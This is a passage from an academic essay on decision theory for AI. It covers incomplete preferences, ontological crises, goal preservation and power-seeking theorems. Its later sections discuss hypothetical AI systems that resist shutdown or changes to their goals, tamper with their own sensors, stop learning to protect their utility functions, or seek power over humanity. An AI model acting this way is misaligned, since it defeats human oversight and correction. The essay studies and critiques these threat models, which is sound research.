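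Gustafsson objects to a similar policy, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He doesn't see what would be irrational about departing when the agent has no preference either way. At the fourth offer, for example, the agent's only reason for not planning to take B⁻ was that it could have had B, and B is no longer available. He may be right that rationality doesn't require the policy, but an AI still has a motive to follow it, because it prevents losses without requiring the AI to give up anything it prefers. To follow it, the AI has to remember what it turned down and pass on that record if it hands the task to a fresh copy of itself.

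In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves theorems about a related rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. This rule builds on one for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, the agent sets aside any option that is worse than another, and then any option it finds exactly as good as one it has set aside. It may pick any of the rest. Petersen applies Bradley's rule to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. If several plans are acceptable now, the agent avoids those it would have ruled out earlier in favor of one of the others.

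The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen's main results cover the methods of choice that the professor could have used:

- A myopic agent that follows Bradley's rule can't be forced into a sure loss if every option has a certain result. It might still pick its way into one.
- A naive agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward.
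- A sophisticated agent that follows the rule gets the same guarantee even if the probabilities do depend on its plans. Bradley's rule alone isn't enough for this agent.
- A resolute agent is safe because it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

These theorems show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies when it knows what choices it may face. They don't show whether AI systems would use a rule that avoids them.

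### Sharing a pizza

An agent might avoid every money pump and still waste opportunities. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate this by imagining that they have to agree on a pizza. They value three of the toppings as follows:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Lorell | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John Wentworth | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Two decision-makers swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Together they behave like an agent with two utility functions, which prefers pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either of them.

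Suppose Wentworth and Lorell have mushroom pizza on 100 evenings and someone offers them anchovy, and on another 100 they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the first swap and Lorell the second, so they eat 100 mushroom pizzas and 100 anchovy. If they sign a contract to drop both vetoes, they eat 100 anchovy pizzas and 100 pepperoni. Lorell's total rises from 400 to 500 and Wentworth's from 300 to 400. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can keep the number of anchovy pizzas the same by dropping one of the vetoes only some of the time, at random.

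After signing the contract, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences or to modify itself to have them.

Thornley replied that the vetoes cause the loss, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent could instead follow the Caprice Rule. It never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, and it picks arbitrarily among the rest. If it knows that a pepperoni offer will follow the anchovy one, it won't stay with mushroom. Wentworth objected that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades will be available. Thornley answered that it can assign probabilities to the possible trades and treat a swap as a lottery over what might follow. If it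 is completely unaware of a trade, missing that trade gives it no reason to change its preferences.

The contract works because Wentworth and Lorell know how often each offer will come. Thornley gives an example in which commitment doesn't help. An agent has a gap between A and B and chooses A with probability p. In one situation, choosing A means missing a sweetened version of A, and in the other, choosing B means missing a sweetened version of B. If the situations are equally likely, the chance of missing out is

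0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. The agent can reduce it by committing to A or B only if one situation is more likely than the other. In a large world, an agent may have little idea which is more likely, and it gives no probability at all to a situation it hasn't thought of.

Preferences can also become more complete without the agent predicting anything. Wentworth and Lorell mention that a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network could select for preferences that lead to better results. Such selection seems to me a more serious threat to preference gaps than any money pump, but it would mainly affect choices like those the agent faced during training. Thornley points out that developers could train an AI to keep some gaps, for example to make it easier to shut down.

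### Do the gaps wear away?

An agent that has swapped A for B and then refuses A⁻ behaves as if it preferred B to A⁻. After enough choices like this, it might behave just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows what choices it may face. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But both plans were acceptable when it started, and both will be acceptable the next time it faces the same choice.

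Wentworth replied that this just moves the trammelling to the start. For shutdown and similar purposes, he cares about what the agent does, not which plans it once found acceptable. If an AI happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it may then try to stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that gaps in an AI's preferences don't alone make it safe to shut down, and that Thornley's proposal needs its other conditions too.

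Wentworth's point matters most for long plans. An AI that picks a plan for running a company over twenty years may pursue it as reliably as an expected utility maximizer would. Petersen's point matters for predicting what the AI will do when it chooses again, or what another copy of it will do. If the AI has a gap between the options instead of a strict preference, we can't expect the same choice each time.

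An unaware agent can face choices that its plan didn't cover. Suppose it picks B over A, thinking that this is its last choice, and then discovers that it can swap B for A⁻. If it follows Thornley's policy, it has to keep B, even though it has no preference between B and A⁻. This restriction is an example of trammelling. Petersen proves some limits on trammelling for cases without chance events. If the agent discovers new choices but no new options, its choice among the acceptable options remains as open as before.

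If the agent discovers new options, some of its choices may become fixed, but not all of them. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. Its choice will then always remain open among at least as many options as there are classes. In Chang's example, the versions of A form one class and the versions of B another, so the choice between A and B remains open.

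However, this proof doesn't apply to the house designs, because we can't sort them into such classes. If we improve the new design by 2, it beats the standard one in every row of the table. The AI can then compare the improved version with both the original new design and the standard one, but it still can't compare those two with each other. Petersen also shows, without requiring classes, that the choice remains open among options the agent can't compare with one another, if no other option is better than any of them. This gives some protection to gaps caused by unawareness, but it doesn't cover a design the AI knows how to improve.

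### When the seller withdraws B

Thornley's policy can block Chang's money pump without foresight. If an agent swaps A for B and is then surprised by an offer of A⁻, it only has to remember that it gave up A to know that it should refuse. Foresight matters when every later option is worse than one the agent turned down. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, and the seller then unexpectedly withdraws B and makes it choose between A⁻ and A⁻⁻. The policy rules out both, and the best the agent can do is take A⁻, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept A.

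Would complete preferences have helped? That depends on how the agent ranked A and B:

- If it preferred B, it would have made the same swap and ended up with A⁻.
- If it was indifferent, it might have done the same.
- If it preferred A, it would have kept A and avoided the loss.

The agent that preferred A was lucky, since it knew no more about the surprise than the others did. If the seller had instead taken A away from anyone who kept it and left them with B⁻, this agent would have lost and the one that preferred B would have been safe. Completeness affects which surprises make an agent lose, but it doesn't protect the agent from surprises in general. Petersen also attributes such losses to unawareness rather than incompleteness.

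The AI that bought the timber ticket ended up in the same position even though its preferences were complete. Once it had thought of bankruptcy, keeping the ticket and selling it were both worse than having kept the dollar it paid.

Completeness could help if the surprises followed a pattern. If sellers often withdraw B, an agent that ranks A above B will do better on average. But an agent with a gap between A and B can learn from the same experience to treat an offer of B as a gamble between B and A⁻, and it may well prefer A to that gamble.

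### A test without trades

Francis and Gustafsson examine a different requirement on agents with gaps, which doesn't involve a series of choices. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B that persists if we sweeten either one. A⁺ and B⁺ are the sweetened versions, and the agent can choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B⁺ | A⁺ |

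According to a principle called stochastic dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The sweetened gamble meets this condition. But if the coin lands heads, the agent will have no preference between B⁺ and A, and if it lands tails, none between A⁺ and B. Since the agent knows that it won't prefer the result of the sweetened gamble, it may seem free not to prefer the gamble itself.

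Francis and Gustafsson reply that an agent can't always adopt the attitudes it will have when it knows more. Suppose one gamble gives A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent knows it won't be indifferent between them after the toss, but it should be indifferent beforehand.

They also consider the reasons behind the gap. Suppose A is a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and B is a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. The sweetened versions pay $1 more. Both gambles give the same chance of a fulfilling career, but the sweetened one pays more on average, so the agent should prefer it.

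Their main argument starts from the idea that if one outcome is better than another in every respect, it shouldn't matter which side of a fair coin brings which. An apple is better than poison in every respect, and so is an orange. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
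| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison and a fruit between two states. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore the state that stays the same, so it is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between the first and the last, which differ only by swapping the apple and the orange. So the agent shouldn't care which side of a coin brings the apple and which brings the orange, even if it can't compare the two fruits. Likewise, it should be indifferent between the plain gamble and its reverse, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than that reverse however the coin lands, so the agent should also prefer it to the plain gamble.

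An agent that follows DiGiovanni's rule satisfies this requirement. If a fair coin decides between the house designs and we improve both by 1, the gamble is worth 1 more in every row of the table, even if we also switch heads and tails. Any agent with a set of utility functions also satisfies the requirement if it prefers one gamble to another whenever all the functions agree. Stochastic dominance therefore rules out some ways of handling gaps, but not gaps themselves.

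It also shows that an agent with gaps can have firm preferences about gambles. In another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples, a job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation in proportion to their amount should prefer the first offer, even if they have a gap between it and each of the gamble's two outcomes. But the AI can't choose between the new design and the standard one this way, because it has no single set of probabilities for calculating the averages.

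## Goals when the agent's picture of the world changes

The house-planning AI couldn't choose between two designs because it had no single set of probabilities, but it could still assign values to a short delay or a collapse. Becoming aware of new possibilities can disrupt those values too. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes as the agent currently describes them, so if the agent replaces its descriptions, the old function may not assign any numbers to the new ones.

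A change in the agent's picture of the world is different from a change in belief. When the AI realized that its supplier could go bankrupt, it had to give the new possibility some probability, but "the timber arrives on time" still meant what it had meant before. Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences relies on consequences keeping their meaning in this way. It is unclear what the axiom would require of an agent whose new picture of the world no longer contains the old consequences.

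### A longer corridor

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, it may predict the future better, but the new model may not include atoms as distinct objects, so the agent may be unable to tell which futures it wants. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

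His solution is to translate each new state into old ones and use their utilities. A map φ gives the probability that a new state s corresponds to each old state r, so that

new U(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × old U(r), summed over every old state r.

De Blanc finds φ, along with a second map from old states to new ones, by comparing how the two models behave. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. A program searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total mismatch.

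In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second row of utilities below applies the same map to a different goal, in which each square is worth 1 more than the square to its left.

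| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if only the right end counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if every step counts | 0 | 1 | about 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

These results are sensible, but the map comes from the best of ten runs, and the program also found other maps that no small change would improve. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, the agent's goal is slightly uncertain. De Blanc grants that the agent might conceivably want to stand one step from the right end, where it would have stood if the corridor had been as long as it thought.

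### Two kinds of warm room

Suppose the house-planning AI also runs the heating, and its model has three states for a room. A warm room is worth 10, a tepid one 7 and a cold one 0. Its sensor responds to heat from both the air and the walls, but the AI has never distinguished the two. It then learns that a fan heater produces warm air and cold walls, while a radiant panel produces cool air and warm walls. The sensor reads "warm" in both cases. The AI could extend its utility function in several ways:

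| What the AI now values | Warm air, cold walls | Cool air, warm walls | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind of warmth | 10 | 10 | either heater |
| Warm air | 10 | 0 | fan heater |
| Warm walls | 0 | 10 | radiant panel |
| Both, each counting for half | 5 | 5 | a tepid room |

The AI knows exactly what each heater does, so more evidence about heaters won't help it choose between the rows. All four rows are coherent and agree with the old utilities wherever the old model applied. If both new states behave much more like the old warm state than like the others, de Blanc's method gives the first row. But his method compares only how states behave, and the difference between air and walls might be what matters to the people in the room.

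The problem would be easier if the AI wanted warmth only as a means to something else. If its goal were the occupants' comfort, it could ask them which room they preferred, and the answer would change its beliefs but not its goal. So an ontological crisis is most serious for things an agent values for their own sake. The concept of comfort might still divide in the same way later.

### Expecting to change your mind

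An agent may predict that its preferences will change without knowing what it will discover. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for this case, Preference Awareness Reflection, which extends Awareness Reflection from credences to preferences. Under this principle, an agent that predicts that only its awareness will change shouldn't also predict that its ranking of any two actions will change.

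"Predict" is a technical term here and refers to averages. Suppose you value a day at the beach at 6 and a day at home at 5, but suspect that you have overlooked some kind of weather. If you think the beach is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 to you once you have thought of that weather, its expected value is 4. This is less than 5, so you predict that you will prefer to stay at home, and the principle forbids you to prefer the beach now. If the two values are instead 2 and 10, the average is 6 and you may prefer the beach, even though there is an even chance that you will reverse that preference.

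Steele and Stefánsson argue that someone who violates the principle would pay to limit their own future choices, although an ordinary Dutch book can't exploit such a person. If you prefer the beach now but expect to prefer home later, you have a reason to pay someone to stop you from staying home. Paying to bind yourself is sometimes reasonable. A man with small children might have a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, because he expects to forget them and want another child. But someone who binds a more aware future self is paying to act on less information, which seems irrational.

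This argument assumes that becoming aware of more possibilities gives you information about what is worth wanting. That is plausible in the beach example, where you may discover fog, but less obvious in the example of the two kinds of warm room, where the AI isn't missing any fact about the heaters. Steele and Stefánsson exempt changes so deep that you would in some sense become a different person, as they do for credences.

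The principle does not restrict how an agent responds to a discovery it never expected, so it allows the heating AI to adopt any of the four rows. Like Awareness Reflection, the principle also permits large changes that the agent expects to balance out.

### Deciding whether to have a child

The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that some life-changing decisions are beyond the reach of rational choice, because you can't know what an experience such as parenthood is like until you have it. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that such an experience can reveal something radically new. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets them function, or find that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy other people's company. But Steele and Stefánsson think that people can still choose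 rationally by asking how a more aware version of themselves would value the outcome:

v(outcome) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(outcome).

Each vᵢ⁺ is a set of values you might have once you are more aware, and P(vᵢ⁺) is how likely you think you are to have those values. If you think the unknown side of parenthood will be worth 8 to you with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, you should value it now at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4. The formula applies if you are sure that only your awareness will grow, expect the probabilities of the possible events to stay the same, and don't mind which values you end up with.

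These numbers might come from talking to parents who resemble you, or from how similar decisions have turned out. Someone who has changed careers several times may have found some of the surprises moderately good and others moderately bad. If parenthood might also change your fundamental values, Steele and Stefánsson would have you consider only the future selves you regard as more enlightened.

This is sensible advice for a person, but it would be harder for an AI to follow. The formula requires old and new values to be on the same scale. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so an AI would need something to connect its scales, such as two outcomes that it describes and values in the same way before and after the change. If its whole ontology changes, it may have nothing to connect them. It would also need a way to tell an enlightened successor from a corrupted one, and the axioms of expected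 utility theory don't provide one.

### When to stop and think

An agent can also work out its values before it acts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that doing so has positive expected value under certain conditions. It uses Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, in which the agent can always divide an option more finely.

Suppose the house-planning AI's best option is an open kitchen, which it values at 10. It expects that some distinction it hasn't drawn yet will divide this option into two equally likely versions, one worth 14 and the other 6. If it goes ahead now, it gets an average of 10. If it first works out the distinction, it can choose the version worth 14, for a gain of 4. The theorem requires that:

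- the AI's present value for the option equals the average value it expects the option to have after refinement, which London and Mohseni call the Refinement Reflection Principle
- it thinks the versions might differ in value
- the option it refines is one of its best, and it can choose between the versions afterward
- refining the option costs nothing.

The third condition matters most because, if the weather decided which version the AI got, the AI could not pick the better one even after working out the distinction.

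If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains steadily shrink toward zero, the AI should keep refining until the next expected gain is less than the cost. For example, if the expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and so on and each refinement costs 1.5, it should refine twice, for a net expected gain of 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

Refinement can also resolve a conflict between values. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might find a way to tell the truth that is more honest and more compassionate than any alternative. They would then not have to decide how much each value matters. Similarly, the house-planning AI might think of a version of the new design that beats the standard one under every probability it considers. An arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange seem to be in conflict until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

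London and Mohseni point out that coherence arguments assume a settled utility function. They conclude that a rational agent should refine its values first and maximize afterward. They call maximizing without refining "strictly dominated", but they prove only that refining is better on average. The AI might look more closely at the open kitchen and find that both versions are worth 6, in which case refining would gain it nothing. The theorem also assumes that the AI has a probability distribution over what its values might become, which is hard to justify if it has no idea what distinctions it will discover. Still, the theorem gives a coherent agent a reason to treat its present utility function as provisional.

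### What would a coherent AI protect?

Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn this prediction into a theorem. Their example is a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug which would let it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

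- If it uses whatever utility function it will have at the time, it exploits the bug.
- If it uses its present utility function but ignores how the change would affect its later moves, it is indifferent and might modify itself by accident.
- If it uses its present utility function and predicts its later moves correctly, it leaves the bug alone, because a successor that is satisfied with everything would win fewer games.

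Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of the last kind makes only harmless changes to itself. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent would modify itself only for a strict gain. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the condition that the utility function must not itself endorse modification. It also notes that some common reinforcement learning agents don't meet the other conditions. For example, an agent without a model of the world doesn't evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function.

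In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss summarizes a paper, written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but the theorem still predicts what an agent will do if its designers build it to judge the future by its present goals.

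The theorem has a more important limit for an agent whose ontology changes. Everitt and colleagues' model assigns utilities to histories of actions and observations, and the possible actions and observations never change. A new theory of physics might change the agent's predictions, but its utility function would still have the same things to evaluate. If the utility function instead evaluated something in the agent's picture of the world, such as warm rooms, a new theory might change or remove what it evaluates.

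Suppose a heating AI expects to learn more about heat and end up valuing either only warm air or only warm walls, with equal probability. Steele and Stefánsson's principle implies that it should now value each heater at 5, so its best immediate choice is a tepid room, worth 7. If it waits until it knows which kind of warmth it values, it can get 10. It would therefore give up as much as 3 units of utility to let its goal develop.

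The second AI already values either kind of warmth at 10, but it expects to give each kind half the weight after learning more. It would then choose a tepid room, which its present utility function values at only 7. It would therefore give up as much as 3 units of utility now to prevent the change. This AI violates Preference Awareness Reflection only if wider awareness alone would cause the change, not if something would corrupt its goal.

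Both AIs maximize expected utility, but one pays to change and the other pays to stay the same. So even if we know that an AI will protect its goal, we don't know what it will protect. It could protect its current utility function, which may mean refusing to adopt a better ontology, or it could protect a rule for translating that function into a new ontology. De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify many possible ontologies before they turn an agent on, and translate its utility function into all of them. Such an agent would have good reason to protect the original function and its translations together, but the programmers would have to anticipate the kinds of ontology it might adopt.

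Without such a rule, an AI may try to stop its goals from developing. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes an agent's utility function and the agent judges the future by its current one, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

### Goals that carry over

Many goals may survive a change of ontology. The goal of reaching the right end of the corridor did, because the agent could recognize that end by sight and reach it by moving right, however many squares there were. Physicists still wanted warm houses after they learned quantum mechanics. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases. An AI that has learned everyday concepts from human writing may reinterpret its goals much as people do, at least in familiar situations, which makes a complete breakdown of its goals unlikely. A more realistic danger is that one of its concepts will turn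 out to cover two things, as "warm" did, and that the AI will choose between them differently from the people it works for.

Even a precisely defined goal can become hard to apply when the agent's picture of the world changes. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system scored by how much diamond it produces, with diamond defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. It may be possible to find those atoms in a computer model based on atomic physics, but it is much harder in one based on quantum physics.

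An agent can almost always keep a goal about its own observations when its picture of the world changes. AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, maximizes the reward signal it receives and can do so whatever it comes to believe about the world that produces the signal. An AI that wants its heat sensor to read "warm" can keep this goal when it learns about air and walls. The goal becomes unclear only if someone replaces the sensor, a case that de Blanc leaves open.

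On this reply, the prediction that a coherent AI will protect its goals still holds, but only for goals that few people would choose to give it. De Blanc rejects such goals because people care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy for it. The heating AI could satisfy its goal by holding a candle to the sensor while the room stays cold. According to the research agenda, agents that are very good at maximizing observed rewards can be expected to find clever ways of seizing control of their observations. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still tamper with what it observes.

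## Goal-directedness and power-seeking without full coherence

An AI that takes control of its own heat sensor gains power over a small part of the world because that serves its goal. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear that it could do this on a much larger scale, taking control from humans because control is useful for almost any goal. The coherence argument adds to this fear by giving a reason to expect that advanced AI will have goals. That reason is weak in large worlds, so it matters how much of the fear depends on it.

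### Three routes to dangerous goals

The case for worrying often runs together three claims:

1. Coherence produces goals. Pressure to avoid losses makes an AI act as if it maximizes expected utility, and so pursue some outcome reliably.
2. Goals produce power-seeking. Power helps with nearly any goal, so an AI with a goal will probably want power too.
3. Training on outcomes produces goals. Developers reward AI systems for results, and this favors systems that bring about results reliably.

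The claim about coherence was already weak in small worlds, because any behavior fits some utility function, and Grace's reply works only for an AI that already has something like preferences. Large worlds weaken it further. But the other two claims don't rely on money pumps. An AI that gets houses built in all kinds of circumstances is goal-directed about houses, even if it has a preferential gap between two designs. If the coherence argument fails, we lose a reason to expect every advanced AI to have goals regardless of how developers made it, but we still have to ask what their methods produce.

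Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses two ways training on outcomes can produce the wrong goals. One is rewarding the wrong thing, as when researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a goal that works well in training leads to bad results elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

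These are large-world problems for the developers, who overlooked the bucket or the places full of keys. Unawareness therefore weakens the argument that coherence produces goals, but makes it more dangerous for training to produce them.

Thorstad doubts that such errors will grow into catastrophes, because the examples involve very simple systems and language models understand a great deal about what people want. When GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer shows that a model can know which plans people would hate. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task, since an agent can know what its developers wanted and still pursue what they rewarded.

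### Power as a wider range of lotteries

The claim that goals produce power-seeking goes back to Omohundro's drives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the claim precise using decision trees, in which an agent moves through choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, each strategy available to the agent would produce a lottery over outcomes. The wider the set of these lotteries, the more power the agent has.

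To represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random, under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. No range of utility functions has zero probability. And the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

For example, suppose a project has three possible outcomes. With its present budget, an AI can raise the probability of any one of them to 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. With a bigger budget it could reach 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. The bigger budget then increases its expected utility by

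0.45 × (highest utility) − 0.15 × (sum of all three utilities),

which is positive unless the three utilities are equal. So almost any agent wants the bigger budget, and many would take a risk to get it. If the AI gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It would accept a gamble on the bigger budget if the chance of ending up with a worthless outcome instead were below 37.5 percent, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.

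Tarsney defines four ways in which option X can give an agent more power than option Y, and proves how a random agent would choose in each case:

| X gives more power because | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| its lotteries include all of Y's and some others | more likely to choose X |
| its lotteries extend beyond Y's in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| its lotteries include all of Y's and some others, after we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose X |
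| its lotteries extend beyond Y's in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose X |

With some idealization, these results cover several of the drives Omohundro predicted. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as destruction. Similarly, an agent can always ignore free information. Money and computing power help with most goals, much like the bigger budget.

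But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict how random agents choose. With three outcomes, one option might let an agent rule out an outcome and leave the other two equally likely. Another might let it raise one outcome to a probability of 0.6 and leave 0.2 for each of the others. Which is better depends on how easy the agent is to please:

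| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The results are most informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximizer can do better than having absolute power, and coming close is nearly as good. Tarsney thinks we may learn rather little from the results if AI systems instead have to live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

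### Wanting power with incomplete preferences

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and is skeptical of the argument that optimization will produce such agents. An agent with incomplete preferences violates this assumption but might still want power. Such an agent might, for example, have several utility functions and prefer one plan to another only if all of them agree.

Most agents of this kind still prefer more power when they give up nothing to get it. Suppose one function values only outcome 1 and the other only outcome 2. On the small budget, the AI might choose probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. On the bigger budget, it could choose 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1, which is better by both functions. The bigger budget always allows such an improvement unless the functions cancel out, as when one values only outcome 1 and the other only avoiding it.

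The AI may have no preference for more power when seeking it is risky. Suppose the AI's two utility functions are the two rows of the table above, one easy to please and the other hard. If it tries for the bigger budget and fails, it gets outcome 3, which has a value of 0 under both functions. Under the hard-to-please function, trying is better if the risk of failure is below 37.5 percent. Under the easy-to-please function, the expected value is 0.75 without the bigger budget and 0.9 with it, so trying is better only if the risk is below about 16.7 percent. Between those two figures the AI has a preferential gap, meaning it prefers neither trying for more power nor going without it.

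Tarsney's argument therefore still supports, without completeness, the claim that an agent would be drawn to power it can gain with little sacrifice. It gives less support to the claim that the agent would take large risks for power, and the most frightening scenarios usually depend on a willingness to take such risks.

### What randomly drawn desires favor

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines a superintelligence with random desires, called Sia, but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. Sia can care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of π, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to gather resources. Reaching a result by gathering resources then counts as a different outcome from reaching it without gathering them, so the richer position no longer offers every outcome the poorer one did.

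Gallow assumes that the expected strength of Sia's desire is the same for every possible world, that the actual strength is as likely to be above this as below it by the same amount, and that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for any two acts A and B in a one-off decision. This holds even if A is disempowering humanity and B is dancing the Macarena.

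Biases appear when there are more than two options or a series of choices. Gallow finds three:

- Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, their good and bad points tend to average out, so the act is less often the best one.
- Sia is more likely to keep its desires, at least in many simple decisions. In Gallow's example, a changed Sia would certainly choose prize a, while an unchanged Sia could choose a or b. If we draw the values of the three possible results independently from the same distribution, the changed Sia's result is the best of them only a third of the time.
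- Sia is more likely to make choices that lead to more choices. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, today's prize has only a one in five chance of being the best, so it will probably wait.

The last bias resembles power-seeking, but Gallow shows that the two can differ. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires may well be more likely to play. It is also unclear whether a world without humans would offer more choices, since other agents often create decisions that Sia would otherwise never face.

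Tarsney and Gallow disagree mainly about what an agent can value, and which account better describes a given AI may depend on its training. If developers reward only results, the AI has little reason to care how it gets them, and Tarsney's account fits better. If they also reward good conduct, the AI may value the means it uses, as Gallow allows, though its desires will then be far from random.

### From useful to catastrophic

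Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to an AI, that the AI would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Each could be true without the next, and Thorstad argues that only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow similarly points out that most people never try to become billionaires, even though being one would be useful to them.

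Thorstad's main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple version, an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room with more options, or shut down, which is a state that leads only to itself. Under most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, going right is at least as good as going left, and either is at least as good as shutting down. An agent that assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown and no more than 2 to any of the seven other states will shut down, but only one in eight rearrangements keeps the 3 on shutdown.

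Thorstad makes three objections to using this result as evidence of catastrophe:

- It concerns whether an agent would avoid shutdown. That matters if the agent is already trying to disempower humanity, but doesn't show that it would try.
- A trick would defeat it. Developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, counting states was a poor guide to its behavior in the first place.
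- Rearranged rewards don't tell us what a real agent wants. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 didn't narrowly escape having these values the other way round.

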